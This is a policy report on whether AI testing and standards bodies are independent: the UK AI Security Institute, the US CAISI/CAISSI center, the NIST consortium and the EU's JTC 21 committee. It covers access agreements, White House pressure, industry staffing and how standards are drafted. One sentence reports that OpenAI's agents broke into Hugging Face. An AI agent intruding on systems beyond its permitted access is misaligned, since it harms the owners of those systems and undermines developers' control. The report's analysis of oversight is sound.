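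It is unclear who made the decision about Mythos 5.1. Mint suggests that Anthropic was following a White House request, but Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the model's release. OpenAI let the institute test Astra at about the same time, so either the companies chose differently or the Americans had already reviewed Astra. Whoever made the decision, the British government could neither order the tests nor find out in advance that they would stop. The evidence does not suggest that Anthropic or the White House was punishing the institute for an unwelcome report, but everyone who works there now knows that it can lose access quickly.

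The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It has published work on several, including a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the American center. But open models are only a partial substitute for closed ones. According to the institute, two leading open models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open models would probably find some dangers months after people had begun using closed models that pose them.

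### Staff, partners and grants

The institute's technical staff include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. CEPA says that hiring from the leading laboratories helped build trust with them. The institute's access depends on that trust, but the trust may come partly from a shared outlook, which is the cultural capture that Kwak described.

People also leave the institute for the AI industry. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. Testers who expect to look for jobs at AI companies have a reason to stay on good terms with them, though Bradley's move does not prove anything about his own work in government.

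In September 2026, the government badly handled a more obvious conflict of interest at another public body. Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The government reportedly decided at first that he could do both jobs if he stayed out of any ARIA business that involved Anthropic. He resigned as chair within days of the news. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked what assessment officials had made before they approved the arrangement and whether they would publish it. ARIA does not test models, but the case suggests that the government was willing to manage this kind of conflict with a promise to stay out of related business, and changed course only when people objected.

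The companies are also the institute's research partners. The institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Joint research can teach the testers things they would not otherwise learn, such as how a developer monitors its own models. It also gives the institute more to lose in a dispute, because a developer that disliked a test result could slow the joint research without breaking its promise of access.

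Grants raise a related problem. The institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. The institute says the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, with new partners. A developer that gave to such a fund would not be paying for tests of its own models, so the conflict of interest would be milder than with testing fees. But the donor might still influence which research questions get money, and academics hoping for a grant might hesitate to criticise the donor or the institute. These risks would be smaller if people with no link to the donors chose the projects and published their reasons.

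Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should not become a research funder, because it should keep its scarce technical staff for work that nobody else can do. They also think it should not lead the government's own use of AI, which is now a job of the department that houses the institute.

### From safety to security

The institute's focus changed along with its name in February 2025. The government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change, although its 2023 evaluation plans had included bias.

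The narrower remit is reasonable in some ways. A hundred specialists cannot study everything, the state has secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that universities lack, and other public bodies can look into discrimination. But a model that treats job applicants unfairly can harm many people even when nobody is using it for an attack, and the institute now has less reason to look for that harm.

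The change is poor evidence of industry capture, since ministers announced it and cited national security. It may still suit the companies, which already have strong reasons to stop their products from helping terrorists but could face complaints from ordinary customers if testing found bias. The AI Now Institute's objection that companies helped set the tests also applies here, because a few technical insiders can more easily control a narrow list of risks.

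In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for a British AI law, one of which was who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). At present, ministers decide which risks the AI Security Institute studies, and the companies decide which unreleased models it can examine for those risks.

### Proposals for legal powers

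In July 2026, Ada found that the institute had built world-class technical capacity but still relied on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, MLex reported. The institute could find risks but could not ensure that they were prevented. If a developer refused to fix a flaw, the institute could tell ministers, but they would have no AI regulator to call on.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto had proposed something stronger, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, written answer, 2025).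 This makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, which has a medical regulator, but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that nobody has released yet.

By August 2026 the government's position had softened a little. Narayan told Reuters that he would consider a law requiring testing if it became the better way to protect the public, and warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He also called Britain's early access to models "really, really unique". Four weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

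Parliament has pressed harder since then. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British protection against AI risks, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of independent verification of safety claims, and of a power to stop. The government had already rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 30 November the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

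Supporters of a law disagree about whether the institute should hold regulatory powers. LabourList's contributor wants to make it the regulator because it already has the experts. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow law on frontier AI but argues that regulatory powers would threaten the AI Security Institute's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Developers may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them, and an institute that had to defend its decisions in court might write more cautiously.

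A law could separate testing from enforcement by giving a regulator the power to demand a model and delay its release, while the institute ran the tests and published the results. The testers would no longer need to please developers to get access, and they would not have to punish anyone. But the regulator would need enough technical staff to understand the results, and it would compete with the institute to hire them.

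No British law could fully guarantee testers access to these models, because American companies develop most of them and keep them abroad. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain. If the White House then told a developer to keep its model from British testers, the company would have to disobey one government or stay out of the British market. The White House would be betting that Britain would rather have the model untested than not at all, and a British government that counts on AI for growth might well allow the sale.

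## The US center from AISI to CAISSI: pressure from industry and from the White House

The American center's most important tie is to the White House, which has power over it that no AI company has. According to press reports, the White House forced out one director in 2026, ended the center's public reports and began to supervise its senior officials. Like its British counterpart, the center also needs developers' consent to test unreleased models.

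### Three names and no statute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under the president's executive order on AI. Its original aims were to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Congress has never authorised the institute, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, so each administration can rewrite its purpose.

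In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research. President Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office, but the institute and its agreements remained in place.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the center's main role was more or less the same. That was fair as far as testing went, since the center would still sign voluntary agreements and evaluate models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign systems for hidden back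 doors.

The U.S. Department of Commerce also listed a task that is harder to combine with testing. The center was to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same small office would therefore look for faults in American models and argue that other countries should regulate those models less. Publishing a serious fault would strengthen the case for foreign regulation.

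On 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. As a result, by mid-October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name apparently brought no new powers or tasks, so the center still works from Lutnick's list.

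### What the companies agreed to

On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). They cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, including work in classified settings. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

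Developers often give the center versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed. This access is valuable because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain detailed information about them, which testers can measure only if the model doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. It therefore had to satisfy both developers, whose agreement it needed for the tests, and the administration, which could change the tests' purpose. NIST's announcement left out the terms that matter most for independence, such as whether a developer can object to publication and what happens if it withdraws.

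Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the tests achieve. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, examined the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic for its Mythos and Fable models. These documents listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found but none that the American center had found. However, the companies write the documents, and the center may have reported problems that they could not or did not want to publish.

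### What is on record about 2026

Much of the story of the center's troubles comes from anonymous officials. Their accounts mostly agree, but some may come from the same people.

| When in 2026 | What is on record | What unnamed officials add |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns became director and left within days | The White House forced him out over his links to Anthropic |
| May | The center announced three agreements, and the announcement later disappeared from its website | White House officials ordered the removal |
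| June | The center stopped publishing its assessments | Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to stop |
| July | Chris Fall, the next director, resigned, and the Commerce Department gave no reason | His appointment was temporary from the start |
| October and November | The center had no permanent director | The White House planned to take in three senior officials, and asked staff to report informally to one of its offices |

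### A director out in four days

Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked. According to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), The Hill also attributed the removal to his ties to Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported only that some officials felt the decision stemmed from the dispute, in an article Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

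Keeping a former Anthropic employee out of the job is defensible, since he would have overseen tests of his old employer's models. But none of these reports mentions a general rule against hiring from the industry, and the government did not apply one. Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had spent nearly four years at Scale AI, according to Mint's *A Peter Thiel protégé is leading Trump’s AI strategy against China*. The AI Now Institute accuses Scale AI of helping to set the center's testing standards.

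If the reports are right, Burns lost his job because he came from Anthropic. That would give everyone at the center a reason to pay attention to which developers the president likes. A tester who is harsh on Anthropic and gentle with its rivals to please the president is no more independent than one who is gentle with every developer.

Fall was a politically safer choice because he had worked in the first Trump administration and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he took over. His resignation on 20 July is weak evidence of pressure. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said everyone had understood the post to be interim. The timing was still awkward, because OpenAI disclosed the next day that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

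Arvind Raman became the center's acting head while remaining director of NIST. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant when the Associated Press reported on the center on 8 November. An acting director who also runs a much larger organisation has little time to defend the center in an argument with the White House.

### The end of public reports

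On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, though companies can refuse. Within about a week, according to the Journal's sources, Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing assessments while the government put the order into effect. The center kept testing in private and was still not publishing in November.

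The British institute published its warning about Claude Mythos in April without giving away a method. In 2025 the center published a comparison of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with American ones. Security might justify withholding parts of a report, or occasionally a whole report, but it is a poor reason for publishing nothing for five months.

The companies do not appear to have asked for the silence. The Journal reported that OpenAI and others had told officials that the center was important and should keep its power, while Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. This looks more like a fight between government offices than regulatory capture by industry. Still, a developer whose model does badly benefits from the silence, because its customers never hear about the result.

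ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. That month, five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration to ask how it decided to restrict access to models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The government had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The senators complained of a "black-box U.S. Government process" and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days.

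By then the White House had reportedly finished its voluntary framework for testing but had not published that either. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to give the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, key documents about the framework. The office had made an agreement with the group in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore cannot see the center's recent findings or the framework under which companies submit their models.

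Publication might matter less if the government acted on the center's private findings. Transformer's account of the decision to block Fable and Mythos suggests that the findings had little effect. The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

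### Reporting to the White House

A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in April 2026 to manage the center jointly with him. In October, the news site reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had commented when Reuters relayed the story (published by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

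The Associated Press (AP) report of November describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. This may be a milder form of the same plan. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

Supporters of the change think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because in the spring the center had the technical knowledge but other people made the decisions. Its results might count for more if its officials were present when decisions were made. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer. Kratsios also has influence over budgets, and he told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly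 benefit from more resources".

Critics fear that the White House would soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration treats the safety of models as a national security question that calls for secrecy, and that this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Informal pressure adds to these concerns because Congress may never find out if an official telephones to ask for a change to a report, whereas a formal instruction would leave a document that Congress could request.

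So far the critics have the better evidence. The center's reports stopped about two months after Lutnick's reported invitation, and one of the two officials he had invited reportedly gave the order to stop them. The extra money has not arrived, but it is too early to rule it out, because Congress sets the budget and the plan to move staff was only weeks old in November.

An institute whose standing depends on one official can also lose it when he leaves. On 19 November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Another White House group, the new Super Intelligence Force, might matter more in future. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the group, which is meant to keep America ahead in AI. None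 of the members Trump announced came from the center or the Commerce Department, judging by the list in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

### A small budget, and OpenAI's offer of support

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts its total resources at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. No company pays for the center's tests, so companies can't influence it through test fees.

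The budget makes it harder to keep the center's staff at a distance from the industry. Kratsios told the House that good testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty" of a few years in government. But these testers would expect to leave, and their obvious next employers are the companies that make AI models.

Thomas Lind, Cairncross's former policy adviser, left the White House in June and joined OpenAI in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*. His is the clearest recent move from government to an AI developer. Nothing suggests that he did the company any favours, but the case shows that a rule covering only the center's own staff would miss some of the people who influence its work.

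In a June policy paper, released around the time of the order to stop publishing, OpenAI called for the center to have more money and more responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the center's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. Taxpayers would provide the money, and OpenAI could not stop the payments if it disliked a finding. A developer might also sincerely want competent testers, since a false alarm could delay a good product and a missed fault could end in disaster.

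OpenAI also had a self-interested reason to support the center. Security agencies were gaining influence over testing under the June order, and analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about national security officials slowing their releases. The center has no power to delay a release, so by building it up OpenAI would strengthen the examiner least able to hinder the company.

Both motives could be real, and the request would look much the same in either case. OpenAI risks very little by supporting a larger budget for a tester it can turn away. Its motives would be easier to judge if it backed a law that gave the center guaranteed access and the right to publish unwelcome findings about OpenAI's models, because those powers could hurt the company.

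### Bills to put the center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led the effort to establish the center in law. He argued in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios agreed that Congress should pass such a law, but he wanted the center to concentrate on standards.

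In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have given the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. They then split the draft into smaller bills. Later that month, the House Science Committee unanimously approved the one that covers the center, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which provides only $20 million a year. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly what the center would need. Transformer's sources said he withdrew it because House rules capped the amount.

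The bill would also require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some members of the committee have discussed putting it in another department, such as Energy or State, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. The original draft would have had the center license the private organisations that audit AI models, which would have made it more like a regulator.

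Transformer argues that a statute would protect the center from political influence and from closure by a hostile administration. The claim about closure is the stronger one. In 2026 the center stayed open and kept its budget and most of its tasks, but it lost a director, its public reports and much of its influence. A law that only made its tasks permanent would not have prevented those losses. The center would need specific protection for its publications and against the removal of its director.

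The bill has also become tied to a much more contentious argument over state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the Science Committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. One of those pieces, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing certain new safety duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later there was still no bill text (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

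As of 24 November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. The version the article describes again includes $100 million a year for the center. If he fails, supporters will have to start again with a new bill in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming majority has promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. The majority could call the center's officials to testify about the missing reports even without a new law, but Trump could veto any bill that limited his control over those officials.

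## Standards written with the industry: the NIST consortium and the EU committee

The AI industry's most important tie to a standards committee is its influence over the choice of tests. A safety institute needs companies to give it access to their models, whereas a committee mostly needs their staff, who help decide what inspectors will later measure.

Two multi-stakeholder consortia do much of this work for AI. In each, companies, public bodies, academics and civil society jointly produce tests, guidance or standards. NIST runs the American one. The European one, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), writes standards for the EU's AI Act. It belongs to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC).

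### How companies can dominate a committee open to all

Companies can come to control a committee without breaking any rules or excluding anyone. Standards take years to write, and the people who write them usually cover their own costs. An engineer from a large company does the work on salary, while a lecturer or a charity's policy officer often has to fit it around another job.

Suppose 20 company employees each spend two eight-hour days a week on a committee, and ten volunteers each spend two hours a week. The companies have two-thirds of the members but supply 320 of the 340 weekly hours, or 94%.

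Those hours matter most at the start of drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in European standard-setting, described the process in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a first draft. Everyone else then has to argue for changes, and anything the company left out may never come up.

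Companies can also outlast their critics, because a group that works by consensus has to keep talking until the objections end, and volunteers can run out of time to object. One expert from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the committee's documents.

Companies can shape a standard without bad faith, sometimes because too few other people volunteer. In his slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport asked for more input to the working group he convenes and wrote "help welcomed" next to the section on measures of bias. If only a company answers an appeal like that, its engineer will decide how to measure bias.

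### What members of the NIST consortium sign

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023. Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. These contracts are separate from the agreements under which developers let the American center test their models. In its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked members to contribute expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure, or space for researchers and meetings.

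The notice offered a contract template only to qualifying applicants. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) referred readers to the contract for the rules on intellectual property. Under the general federal law on such agreements, a partner can normally keep inventions its employees make, and the government gets a free licence to use them. But the consortium mainly produces guidance and draft standards, and a company can gain a lot from shaping those without owning them.

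NIST screens applicants and accepts those with complete letters of interest on a first-come, first-served basis. It had received more than 600 letters by mid-January 2024. The published rules reserve no seats for consumers, workers or independent researchers, and individuals cannot join. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes, but supplying staff for the work afterwards is expensive.

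NIST says the consortium brought together more than 280 organisations, but NIST's member list of 20 October 2026 has only 190 entries. They divide roughly as follows:

| Type of member | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including consultancies and law firms | 99 | 52% |
| Trade associations and other industry groups | 14 | 7% |
| Universities and their research centers | 44 | 23% |
| Nonprofits, think tanks and research institutes | 31 | 16% |
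| Government bodies | 2 | 1% |

Some of these labels are debatable, and three universities appear twice, but companies and their associations clearly make up more than half of the list. Only a few members, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance and the World Privacy Forum, mainly represent people whom AI might harm.

The AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center were on NIST's first member list (2024) but are missing from the latest one, which includes no trade union. The chipmaker AMD, Bank of America and Stanford have gone too, which suggests this was not simply a purge of critics. NIST gives no reasons for the changes. It required existing members to sign an amended agreement in 2026, so some may have refused, lost interest or not finished the paperwork.

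### Who sets the agenda, and who may talk about it

NIST chooses the consortium's topics, although members can influence the work once it starts. NIST tells applicants that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". In 2026 it set up six task groups on subjects including evaluation methods, ways to document models, and chemical and biological security.

One of the groups writes "zero drafts", which are preliminary standards that NIST will submit to private standards bodies. Companies therefore get two chances to shape the same text, first in the consortium and then in a process led by the private sector. In a statement NIST collected from consortium members, Amazon said it hoped to "help inform international standards in the interest of our customers".

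In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The amended agreement limits what members can say about the consortium to one approved paragraph, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but they are supposed to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST gives the complete list of activities only to members.

This removes much of the benefit of including outsiders. A consumer group that thinks a company is steering a task group can object at the meeting, but under NIST's guidance it should not warn the public. The restriction has a sensible purpose, because without it a company could use its membership to suggest that NIST had approved its products. But NIST could prevent that by banning promotional claims without restricting criticism.

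### How "safety" left the name

The consortium's original purpose was to support "safe and trustworthy" AI. Its tasks included developing benchmarks for abilities that could cause harm and guidance on red-teaming. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said it would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI.

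NIST also changed the expertise it asks for. The 2023 notice listed 17 fields. By October 2026 NIST had dropped seven of them, including AI safety, fairness and red-teaming, and added security vulnerabilities. It had also replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most of the list. NIST kept some of the safety work under the new name by restarting the group on chemical and biological security and assigning another group to assess AI's risks.

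The change appears to have come from the government. NIST (2026) justified it by citing President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI and his administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Members then had to sign an amendment accepting NIST's decision. MeriTalk noted that "safety" had also been removed from the American institute's name almost a year earlier.

Companies may have welcomed the change or lobbied the White House for it, but none of these documents shows that they did. When the consortium began, Adobe and AMD publicly praised its work on safe AI. A more balanced membership would not have preserved the consortium's original purpose, because members had no vote on it.

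### Why a European standard has legal force

The authorship of European standards matters more, because they can settle whether a company has obeyed the law. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, the provider of a program that screens job applicants has to reduce the risk to their fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, but the Act does not say how much bias is acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to fill such gaps:

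1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, as it first did for AI in May 2023.
2. Working groups in JTC 21 write a draft.
3. The national standards bodies collect comments from the public and vote.
4. The Commission checks the result against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes the text a harmonised standard with legal effect.
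5. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

A company may choose another method, but then it has to show that the method satisfies the law, so most companies will probably prefer the standard. Providers of most high-risk systems may also carry out the required assessment themselves. A company could therefore check its own product against a standard its own engineers helped write, and the law would presume that the product complied.

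How much that presumption assures depends on what the standard requires. Shrishak gives the example of a rule requiring a company to follow a fixed number of steps to find and reduce bias in its data. The company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

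European lawmakers had previously used harmonised standards mainly for the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. Engineers can measure whether a toy catches fire, but deciding how much discrimination is tolerable involves moral and political judgement. Technical knowledge gives a company no special authority to make that judgement.

### Who writes for JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others from colleagues' posts, talks and online profiles.

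Of the 143 people on the list, companies employed 54 and consultancies another 24, together 55% of the total. Universities and think tanks had 23 people, and civil society had 13. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

This count is useful but rough. It may overrepresent people who sell consulting services, since they have a good reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn and civil servants may not. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias, but it could not confirm every person's membership. The list was also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 300.

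Industry's share of the committee depends on how many members are missing from the list and where they work. If the committee had exactly 200 members, including all 143 on the list, the 78 people from companies and consultancies would make up 39% of it. If the other 57 members also came from industry, the share would be 68%. With 300 members, it could be anywhere from 26% to 78%.

The European Commission has not settled whether industry holds a majority on the committee. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That claim came from a questionnaire launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate, and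 the results are on a platform closed to the public. It is also unclear whether the "independents" include consultants with corporate clients.

Neither count measures who does the work. An official on one national committee said about twenty people followed its activities and at most five wrote standards. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, also report unequal participation and influence in the committees, and they worry that the standards will keep start-ups out of the market. Their criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to business because Robert Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association.

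A large company with offices across Europe can also join several national standards bodies and seek a place in each delegation. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants do not have to disclose publicly whose interests they represent. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed by the national body, but can still influence the discussion by choosing what to emphasise.

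### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest test of corporate influence was an argument over an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards, which CEN and CENELEC often adopt. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that most of the 11 AI documents CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025 came from ISO and IEC.

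This helps companies that sell in many countries, because they can follow one set of rules. It also moves decisions to international bodies, where companies appear to have more influence. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies almost completely dominated the international AI work. The European civil society groups with a right to attend JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings.

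According to an expert who worked on both committees, large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the European editor for the same subject. Critics objected that ISO/IEC 42001 dealt with how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act deals with products. It also treated risk as risk to the organisation, so a company might have weighed harm to people's rights against lost profit.

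The companies lost when the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's requirements on quality management, and JTC 21 had to work through the subject line by line. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It was EN 18286, the European committee's own standard for quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that a company that follows it is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management.

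This shows that companies can supply the editor and a ready-made text and still fail to get the standard they want. But they failed only because the mismatch between the text and the law was unusually clear, and the argument delayed work on the subject by more than a year.

### What the delays did

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). ETUC reported in December that JTC 21 also planned strict time limits for dealing with comments. Such limits stop a company from dragging out an argument, but they also favour participants who can work on a draft full time.

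The EU then delayed the law's duties for high-risk systems because the standards were not ready. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the lack of guidance and harmonised standards made that date unrealistic for many businesses. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

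Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of delaying on purpose. The companies benefited from the extra time, but that is weak evidence that they intended the delay. Part of it came about because other experts refused to accept a text that large companies wanted, and because writing standards for fundamental rights was new to everyone. Whatever the cause, a committee can postpone a law by missing its deadlines, even if nobody votes against the law.

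### The code that independent experts wrote

The EU used a different method for general-purpose models, whose developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the AI Act. The Commission put independent experts in charge of drafting the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions.

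When an independent expert writes the first draft, a company has to persuade someone who does not work for it, but in JTC 21 the company's own employee may be the author. The code was also quicker to draft. Its first version appeared in November 2024, less than four months after the Act became law. More than three years passed between the first request for AI standards and the publication of EN 18286. But the code did not have to wait for national votes or apply to every kind of high-risk product.

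The drafters wrote the code, but the companies still had access to them. Developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025, before the final text existed, that the developers would do the bulk of the work. Its account is good evidence that the companies had better access to the drafters, but much weaker evidence that they got the code they wanted.

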